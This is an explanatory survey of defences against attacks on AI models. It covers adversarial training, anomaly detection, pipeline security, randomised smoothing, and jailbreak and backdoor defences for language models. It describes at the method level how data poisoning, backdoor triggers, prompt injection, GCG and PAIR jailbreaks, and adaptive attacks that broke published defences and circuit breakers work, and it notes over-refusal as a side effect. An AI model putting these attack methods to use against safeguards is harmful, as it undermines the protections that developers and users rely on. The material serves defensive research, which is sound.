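# Adversarial training, anomaly detection and training-pipeline security for AI models

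## What the three defences protect and when they act

Adversarial training, anomaly detection and training-pipeline security protect an AI model against people who try to make it misbehave. Some attackers target a finished model through its inputs, for example with a cleverly worded request or with instructions hidden in a web page that the model will read. Others attack earlier, by tampering with the data, code or files from which a developer builds the model. Adversarial training prepares a model for hostile inputs before its release. Anomaly detection flags inputs, or patterns of activity inside the model, that look abnormal. Pipeline security restricts and records who can change the data, code and files used in training.

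In 2004 researchers showed that spammers could get past machine-learning filters by adding innocent words to their messages, and from 2014 others fooled image-recognition networks with changes too small for a person to notice. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also be fooled by altered inputs, and they have a further weakness in that they can take instructions from almost any text they process.

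### How a language model is made, and where attackers can intervene

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It uses InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, to illustrate the usual stages of training.

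In pretraining, the first stage, the developer collects a very large amount of text, much of it low-quality text from the web, and trains the network to predict the next token. This produces a base model, which can continue a text in almost any style but does not reliably answer questions or decline requests. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller, higher-quality dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers use this stage partly to curb harmful outputs.

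At deployment, the developer either hosts the model and sells access to it or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Other companies then build on the model. They may fine-tune it again, write standing instructions for it (a system prompt), or connect it to documents, email and other software so that it can act as an agent. Few organisations train a model from scratch, because a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. A model's training pipeline is the data, code, machines, accounts and files used to produce it. The files include checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saves during or after training.

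Anyone who can publish a web page can place text where a developer may collect it for pretraining. Data poisoning means planting training examples that give the finished model a behaviour the attacker wants. If that behaviour appears only in the presence of a particular signal, such as an odd phrase, it is a backdoor, and the signal is its trigger. Casper and Mindermann (2026) point out in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that web datasets are hard to inspect because they are so large. An attacker may also need to plant very few documents, since experiments have created a backdoor with as few as 250.

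Attackers have more direct routes at later stages. A company that downloads a model someone else trained may receive a backdoor with it, an attack that Vassilev and colleagues class as model poisoning. An employee with access to the training machines, or an intruder with that employee's password, can edit the data, the code or a checkpoint without going through the web.

Once the model is in use, attackers act through its inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately chosen or altered to make a model err or misbehave. Language models face two main kinds. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or email, to divert it from its user's task. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these failures to a design in which data and instructions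 reach the model through the same channel. They compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a website form runs as a command to the database behind it.

### What each defence does

Adversarial training trains a model on attacks against it so that it learns to withstand them. People or an automated search produce inputs on which the current model fails. The developer pairs each input with the response the model should have given, such as a refusal or a correct label, and trains on the pairs. The search can then start again on the updated model. For image classifiers, researchers write this as a min-max problem, in which the attack maximises the model's error and training minimises it. Since the protection lies in the weights, it needs no extra software once the model is in use. However, adversarial training can also cause over-refusal, where the model refuses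 harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

Anomaly detection flags cases that differ from a trusted set of examples taken to be normal. It doesn't need examples of the attack it is meant to catch. A case may be a user's message, a training document or the model's activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. The detector gives each new case an anomaly score and raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold. Someone still has to decide how to respond to an alarm, such as by blocking the answer, logging the case or having a person review it.

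Pipeline security applies ordinary computer security measures to how a model is built. Developers limit who can change a dataset or the training code, require a second person to approve changes, keep logs, and sign files cryptographically so that later changes can be detected. Much of this work helps establish provenance, a verifiable record of where a dataset or model file came from and who changed it.

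| Defence | When it acts | What the attacker is assumed to control | What it protects against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | During training, with effects that last into use | Inputs: a user's messages, or web pages and emails the model reads | Attacks like those in the training examples | Kinds of attack absent from those examples; backdoors whose trigger the developer has not found |
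| Anomaly detection | Mostly in use, on inputs or activations; also on data before training | Inputs or some training examples, but not the trusted set | Cases unlike the trusted set, including new kinds of attack | Attacks that resemble normal cases; anything harmful already in the trusted set |
| Pipeline security | During data collection, training, storage and distribution | Some part of the pipeline: a data source, an account, code or a file | Unauthorised changes to data, code and checkpoints | Hostile inputs to an untampered model; harmful material that arrives through an approved route |

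The last entry in the table matters for web data because a signature on a dataset proves only that nobody has altered it since it was signed. If the dataset already contained a poisoned page, the signature is still valid.

The three defences suit different kinds of attack, as the example of a car's camera system for reading road signs shows. An attacker might put stickers on a stop sign, shaped and placed so that the system reads it as a speed-limit sign. This is a hostile input, and Vassilev and colleagues list this misreading among the well-known cases. Adversarial training is well suited to this attack because the developer can generate thousands of altered signs and train the system to read them correctly.

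An input can also be unfamiliar without any attack, as when snow covers half the sign and the system learned from photographs taken in a warm country. The developer never thought of snow, so no training example prepares the system for it. An anomaly detector can still flag the image as unlike the trusted set, and the car can slow down or hand control to the driver.

To poison a dataset, a contractor who labels the training photographs might add pictures of stop signs bearing a small yellow square and label them as speed limit signs. The trained system passes its tests because no test photograph contains a yellow square, but it misreads a real stop sign when an accomplice sticks a yellow square on it. The useful measures here come before training. A second person can check the labels, and the developer can record who supplied each photograph.

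None of these defences can replace the others. Adversarial training would expose the contractor's backdoor only if the search for attacks happened to include yellow squares. An anomaly detector might flag the square on the road, but if its trusted set came from the same contractor, it would treat yellow squares as normal. Pipeline security therefore protects the material the other defences depend on. But even with a flawless pipeline, the system would misread the stickered sign, because ordinary training on clean data leaves models open to adversarial examples.

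All of this also assumes that the defender keeps control of the model. People who download its weights can run it without any detector or retrain it. The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples undid "unlearning", a technique for suppressing harmful knowledge.

### Anomaly detectors and attack classifiers

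An anomaly detector learns only from harmless cases and measures how far a new case lies from them. It is easy to confuse with a more common safeguard, the classifier trained on known attacks, because both may read a user's message before the model answers it and both produce a score that someone compares with a threshold. The classifier, however, learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless cases and finds whatever separates the two groups.

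Banks use both ideas to detect fraud. A classifier trained on past fraud recognises patterns thieves have used before, such as a tiny test payment followed by a large one. An alert that fires when a card is used in a country its owner has never visited needs no record of past thefts, so it can catch new kinds of theft, but it also fires when the owner goes on holiday to a new country.

AI systems face the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. A classifier tends to be more accurate than an anomaly detector on attacks like those it has seen, but it may miss a new attack that resembles none of its training examples. An anomaly detector has some chance of catching the new attack, but it will also flag a harmless request in a rare language or an unusual file format, because its score measures unfamiliarity rather than malice. An attacker who knows this can try to make a hostile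 input look ordinary.

Unfamiliarity and hostility are separate properties of an input, and robustness researchers treat them separately. Casper and Mindermann define a robust system as one that continues to behave as intended on both unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) uses the term non-adversarial robustness only for changes in a model's outputs that come from shifts in the data, a category that includes the snow-covered sign but not the stickered one.

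Developers also choose where to place a detector. Bengio and colleagues list five options: the computing hardware, the inputs, the model's internal computations, the written reasoning that some models produce before an answer, and the outputs. Classifiers and anomaly detectors can work at any of these points, so readers can't tell from the word "monitor" which method a developer is using.

### Defence in depth

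Because every safeguard has gaps, developers combine several, a strategy called defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues compare the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, with harm resulting only where the holes in all the slices line up. The more often the holes line up, the less protection the combination gives.

Take three layers that each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, so that passing one layer makes an attack no likelier to pass the next, then of 1,000 attacks 100 get through the first layer, 10 of those through the second and 1 through the third. The joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If instead the same 100 attacks defeat all three layers, the joint rate is 10%, and the second and third layers have added nothing. The general rule multiplies conditional rates:

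P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

If B and C each miss half of the attacks that reach them, 25 of the 1,000 attacks succeed, or 2.5%. That is a quarter of the rate for one layer and 25 times the rate for three independent layers. Each layer misses 10% when tested alone in both three-layer cases, so only a test of the whole stack can distinguish them.

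It is a reasonable first guess that layers fail independently in accidents, but not under attack, because attackers look for inputs that pass every layer. Adaptive attacks are designed to do this using knowledge of the defence they face. Bengio and colleagues report research in which even multiple layers were vulnerable to attacks built to break each of them. Layers also fail together when they share a source, as with two filters trained on the same list of known jailbreaks. Adversarial training uses examples of attacks, anomaly detection uses examples of normal cases, and pipeline security uses records of changes, which is some reason to expect their failures to overlap less.

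Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts against a stack of defences that misses 0.1% of attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attack success rate (the share of attempts or of targeted behaviours for which an attack works) therefore means little without the number of tries.

### How two international reports assess adversarial training

The Second Key Update (Bengio and colleagues, November 2025) describes adversarial training as an important but "imperfect" defence against misuse. It reports that developers improved the method during 2025 by scaling it up and changing the training algorithms, while attackers kept devising new attacks that worked on new models. Developers reported that the success rate of prompt injection had fallen slightly over time, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. (The update uses "prompt injection" broadly for inputs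 designed to circumvent safeguards, including jailbreaks.) If the ten tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, that would correspond to a success rate of about 7% per try.

In the Singapore Consensus, a safety research agenda that came out of a meeting in May 2026, Casper and Mindermann call adversarial training against diverse attacks "a standard but flawed defense". They cite a competition that found over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 production AI systems, though that count is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. They also credit developers with making their safeguards much harder to break. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes technical safeguards in general similarly: harmful outputs have become harder to obtain, but users can still sometimes get them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

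This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Casper and Mindermann also worked on the Second Key Update, Yoshua Bengio sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, and both documents rely on the same competition. Still, the two findings they share are compatible. One concerns how much effort an attack takes, and the other concerns whether a persistent attacker succeeds within ten tries. Requiring more effort deters casual users, but it matters less to a well-funded group that needs to succeed only once.

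### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these defences. *Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. A separate paragraph covers errors and faults that involve no attacker. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed these duties, partly because technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of stand-alone uses. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date, but providers and deployers of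 systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

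## Adversarial training of image classifiers

Researchers developed adversarial training on image classifiers, neural networks that label pictures as, for example, "cat" or "truck". Images suit the problem because a researcher can set an exact limit on how much an attacker may change each pixel. Text has no equally natural measure of a small change, which complicates the method for language models. Most of the work uses a few public datasets. MNIST has small greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

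### History: the discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. The search succeeded on every network they studied, with changes that were hard to see. AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled a series of slightly altered photographs "ostrich". Random noise did much less damage. On MNIST, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left a network 51% accurate, while its accuracy on the adversarial images was zero.

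Some of the altered images also fooled networks that the researchers had trained separately, even on a different half of the data, so an attacker might not need access to the target network. Szegedy and colleagues tried to make networks more robust by mixing a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data. A small MNIST network trained this way had an error rate below 1.2% on ordinary digits, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained without adversarial examples. However, their search for adversarial examples was too slow for the method to be practical.

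### Why many small changes add up

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed an explanation that applies even to a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. For example, a classifier might have 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and give a certain image a score of 0.5, where any score above zero produces the correct label. An attacker who may change every input by up to 0.1 does the most damage by lowering the inputs with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so all 100 changes lower it by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5, and the label is wrong.

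In general, the score can shift by up to ε × m × n, where ε is the largest change allowed to each input, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and in the example they would typically move the score by only about 0.1. The attack becomes easier as n grows. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. With the same weights and the same score of 0.5, an attacker could bring the score to zero by changing each number by 0.0016 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than half of one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

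Training works on the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. The logistic loss for a score s is ln(1 + e^(−s)), which is about 0.47 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.97 at −0.5. Ordinary training lowers the 0.47, and adversarial training lowers the 0.97. For a linear model, the worst-case loss has an exact formula:

worst-case loss = ln(1 + e^(ε × W − s)), where W is the sum of the sizes of all the weights

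Here W is 10, so ε × W is 1.0. A model can lower this loss by relying on fewer inputs. Suppose it reached the same score of 0.5 using only 20 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.1. The worst attack would then lower the score from 0.5 to 0.3, so the label would still be correct and the loss would be 0.55. However, the model would no longer use any evidence in the other 80 inputs, which could make it less accurate on ordinary images.

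Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, then changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. It needs only one gradient calculation per image, so the researchers could generate new attacks throughout training. An MNIST network with ordinary training mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked digits. Giving clean and attacked digits equal weight in training reduced the error rate to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more.

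### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that most later work uses. They wrote the goal as a single objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and L for the loss. E means the average over images, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For CIFAR-10, the researchers let S contain every change that moves each of the image's 3,072 numbers by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. This limit is written as ε = 8/255 and is called an ℓ∞ limit, meaning that it applies to the largest single change. If the worst-case loss for an image is close to zero, no change in S can make the network misclassify it.

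Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Add a random change within the limit to a training image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each number in the image.
3. Move each number by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
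4. Project the image back into S. Any number that has moved more than 8 from its original value returns to the limit, and all numbers stay between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2.
6. Keep the original label, compute the loss on the altered image, and adjust the network's weights to lower it.
7. Go on to the next images, attacking the updated network.

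Steps 1 to 5 are the inner search for the worst change, and step 6 is the outer update. In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α × sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient with respect to the image and Π is the projection. Consider a number whose original value is 120, so that it may range from 112 to 128. If it starts at 125 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 127, then to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. If the sign of the gradient then changes, the next step takes it down to 126. In the linear example the gradient never changes, so one large step finds the worst case. In a deep network it changes as the image moves, which is why the search needs several steps.

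PGD could still miss a much more harmful change, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They also found that networks trained on large one-step attacks could learn to resist those attacks while remaining defenceless against PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues measured their 17.9% error rate against a one-step attack, so it is weak evidence of robustness.

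Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network gave these results at a limit of 8/255:

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| One-step attack | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

With ordinary training, the same design of network reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, the standard CIFAR-10 network, which also had ordinary training, is 94.78% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under attack. Adversarial training had thus raised accuracy under attack from zero to nearly half. It also required a large network, as very small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label.

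### Lost accuracy and the need for data

Other adversarially trained models also lose accuracy on clean images, as the model in that experiment did when it fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary models. The adversarially trained models had lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is the least certain because most of those comparisons used a related design. The ten exact matches give an average of 14.0 points. Bunzel also reports gaps of up to 29.5 points, but those are measured against the best ordinary model of any design, so they include differences unrelated to adversarial training.

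For a company with few attackers and many ordinary users, losing eight points of clean accuracy may outweigh the gain in robustness. Developers can reduce the loss by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, an ensemble of this kind on RobustBench, is 95.19% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 69.71% accurate under attack. Its clean accuracy is as high as a typical ordinary network's, but it is four points less robust than the best single network and requires running two networks.

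Part of the loss reflects a shortage of data. A robust classifier must correctly label every allowed variation of each training image as well as the image itself, which takes a more complicated boundary between classes than an ordinary classifier needs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that even in a simple mathematical model of data, robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning. The result holds for any training algorithm and any type of model. In practice, adversarially trained networks tend to memorise their training images. Past a certain point in training, their robustness on new images declines while the training loss keeps falling.

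Since 2021 the leading teams have filled the gap with synthetic images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the current method. Researchers train a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, on the CIFAR-10 training set and use it to generate up to 50 million new images. They then train the classifier on these images with ten PGD steps per image and a loss called TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. Huang and colleagues further improved both clean and robust accuracy by also training the classifier to match the diffusion model's activations.

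Two RobustBench entries from the same 2024 paper, both using the same loss function, suggest how much the extra images help. Without synthetic images, the network was 85.31% accurate on clean images and 57.09% accurate under attack. A slightly smaller network trained with 20 million synthetic images reached 92.16% and 67.73%. Other settings may also have differed, but both figures rose together, so greater robustness doesn't always require lower clean accuracy. The main drawback is the extra computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that a ten-step attack multiplies the computation for each training iteration by nine, before counting the larger dataset.

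### Changes outside the training set

The min-max objective covers only the changes in S. The MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues held up well against changes no larger than those used in training, but its accuracy fell sharply soon after changes exceeded that limit. Changes allowed under a different kind of limit can also fool a network. An ℓ∞ limit allows a tiny change to every pixel, while an ℓ2 limit restricts the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so an attacker can alter a few pixels strongly if the rest stay almost the same. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited robustness under other measures.

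The weakness persists in much newer models. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature survey combined with an automated testing tool, reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points for ten models when the score is the worst result across several such measures. A sticker on a stop sign changes a small area completely, which puts it outside the usual limits, so an ℓ∞ robustness score does not show whether a model can withstand one.

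### Defences that only hid their gradients

PGD depends on useful gradients, and some defences appeared to work only because they removed those gradients. For example, a filter might round every pixel value before the network receives it. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The adversarial images still exist, and an attacker who finds them another way can use them.

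Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven, including a method for detecting adversarial images, relied on this effect. Some included steps with no usable gradient, like the rounding filter. Others added randomness, so that each gradient pointed in a different direction, or ran such long chains of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit. The researchers designed an adaptive attack for each type. They replaced steps that had no gradient with smooth approximations when calculating the direction of attack, averaged over many random draws to counter the randomness, and reformulated the search to avoid the long chains.

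These attacks completely broke six of the seven defences, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the other. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept an accuracy of 47%, close to the original claim. This evidence favours adversarial training over those seven defences, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that any measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because an undiscovered attack may lower it.

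Attack results can reveal hidden gradients. An attacker with full access to a network should succeed at least as often as one without it, and a repeated attack should succeed at least as often as a single-step one. If the weaker attack succeeds more often, hidden gradients are probably obstructing the stronger one. The success rate should also rise towards 100% as the permitted change grows, since an attacker with no limit can replace the whole image.

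The problem continues to distort results. RobustBench scores every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also lists a lower figure if someone finds an attack that works better. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, adds an operation to an already trained network to suppress small variations in its activations. It seemed to set records until an adaptive attack used the smooth-approximation technique. RobustBench shows the same reversal on CIFAR-100:

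| Network that MeanSparse modified | Robust accuracy before | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the modified network was slightly less robust than the original. The higher figure is still cited, and Bunzel gives 75.28% as the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 model.

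### Robust accuracy in 2026 and the remaining gap

The best established result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71% accuracy under attack, from a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images. It led RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. The network mislabels 632 of the 10,000 test images without any attack (93.68% clean accuracy) and another 1,997 under attack. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04% on the same test, so adversarial training has gained almost 30 points since 2017. The record has not improved since 2024.

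To find out whether larger networks and more data would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the resources used:

loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. The fitted law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic data. Reaching human-level performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times the computation used for the record network. That would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This estimate is a long extrapolation that assumes today's training methods and network designs.

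The researchers suspected that the attack might explain the ceiling, because some altered pictures no longer show the labelled object. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. Assuming people would recognise every image the network got right, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 images invalid because they showed no clear object or now looked like something else. With those removed, the network scored 79.49% and people about 96%.

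The network scores about 17 points below people on either count, so flawed test images account for only part of its shortfall from 100%. The three raters are a small sample and, as members of the research team, not very independent. The attack was also designed to fool the network rather than the raters, so their score measures how many pictures remained recognisable, not how well people resist attacks aimed at them.

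Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the rest of the gap. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to one class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence, and estimated the set's dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which its images vary. Real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class had a dimension of roughly 10 to 20. For an ordinary network, the set's dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the set included images that look like noise to a person. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any picture, so a small change is enough to move a picture into it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with lower dimensions, which is consistent with this explanation, but even the most robust networks were still far from the figure for real photographs. The correlation doesn't prove that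 reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

All the robust accuracies above measure how often particular attacks failed. Randomised smoothing instead gives a mathematical guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) presents its standard form, which makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs a classifier on all of them and outputs the most common label. The noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), and the standard deviation σ sets its strength.

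The guarantee works because an attacker can move the image but doesn't control the noise. The noisy copies of the original and of the altered image form two clouds that overlap heavily if the change is small compared with σ. Whatever the classifier does, the share of copies with a given label can differ only so much between the two clouds. If the original share is p, a change of ℓ2 length r leaves it at no less than

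Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. As long as the share stays above one half, no other label can win. The label is therefore safe against every change shorter than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Suppose that σ is 0.25, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and that 930 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the label "truck". The true share could be a little lower than 93%, so the defender uses a cautious estimate of 90%, which holds with about 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A change of length 0.25 could lower the share of "truck" to 61% at worst, and lowering it to 50% would take a length of at least 0.32. These limits hold against any future attack because the proof makes no assumption about how the attacker searches.

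The guarantee covers only the stability of the label, so if the classifier has mistaken a bus for a truck, the label "truck" is what stays stable. It also applies to one image at a time, only to changes shorter than R, and only to the smoothed classifier, not to the underlying network run without noise. The usual benchmark allows each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to move by up to 8/255. Moving all of them by that much gives a change of length 1.74, more than five times R. A change of length 0.32 spread evenly over the image moves each number by only about 1.5/255. Adding more noise raises σ but makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p.

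Smoothing also requires running the network many times for each image. Huang and colleagues observe that defences with proofs often need extra computation like this or resist actual attacks less well than adversarially trained networks. Defences with other kinds of proof have similar drawbacks. For example, a small network from 2020 listed on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy lies between these figures, but it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

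The noise does not have to be Gaussian or applied to pixels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalises the argument and uses it against data poisoning in which the attacker changes some of the training labels but not the images.

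## Adversarial training of language models and the inputs it misses

Adversarial training also makes language models harder to attack, but they can still fail on simple rewordings. A model may resist a string of characters optimised over hours of computation, then comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attribute these failures to training data that cover too few ways of phrasing a request. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a second language model to write more varied requests.

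### Why text is harder than images

An attacker can make slight changes to an image's pixels, using the gradient to find changes that raise the loss. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't change a token slightly and has to replace it with another. A 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^100 possible forms. The best-known automated attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist promising replacements, runs the model on them, keeps the best and repeats.

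Developers can train a model on GCG attacks, but finding each attack is slow. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) calculate that R2D2, an early method of this kind, needs about 2,570 passes through the network to produce one training example. On a single AI chip, one R2D2 update of the model's weights took 26 minutes.

Text also has no natural counterpart to S, the set of small changes that an image attacker may make. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one token but reverses the meaning, while a translation may share no tokens with the original but keep its meaning. A limit on the number of changed tokens would allow the added "not" and exclude the translation.

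The correct output is also less definite for a language model than for an image classifier. A photograph of a truck has one right label, but a model can refuse a request in many ways and comply in many more. Developers therefore usually pair each harmful request with two sample answers, a refusal and a harmful reply, and train the model to make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely.

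### Four earlier defences

Xhonneux and colleagues propose continuous adversarial training (CAT), which avoids the search over tokens. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be changed by any amount. CAT adds a perturbation to every embedding in a harmful request, adjusts it in ten gradient steps to make a chosen harmful answer more likely, and then trains the model to refuse anyway. The perturbed embeddings rarely match real tokens that a user could type, but some of the resistance carried over to real text. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request, succeeded on 10% of 40 requests against a CAT-trained version of Zephyr-7B, compared with 40% for R2D2, which needed at least 299 times as much computation as CAT. PAIR still often succeeded against two other CAT-trained models. Because the harmful requests in the training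 data were commands, the trained models also tended to refuse harmless commands and to answer harmful questions that were phrased politely.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the perturbation deeper in the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed the activations at four layers to produce a particular harmful answer, then trained the model to refuse under those changes. They reasoned that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so training there might reach the source of the behaviour. Their final recipe combines LAT with embedding perturbations. On Meta's open-weight model Llama3-8B, it cut the success rate of GCG from 20% to 1%. The success rate of attacks that force the opening words of the answer fell from 49% to 7%, compared with 14% after refusal training without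 perturbations. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. They also used LAT to remove backdoors.

Circuit breakers involve no search for attacks. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, start from the idea that many different attacks lead to similar activations once the model begins a harmful answer. They train the model to change those activations by minimising

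rerouting loss = max(0, cos(new activations, original activations))

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A second loss keeps activations on ordinary conversations close to their original values. The resulting model may begin a harmful answer, but its output then becomes incoherent. Across nine attacks and a test with no attack, the average success rate on Llama3-8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of general ability. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) then reached 100% success with a few simple changes to an attack on the embeddings. Such attacks require the model's weights, so they matter most for models that anyone can download.

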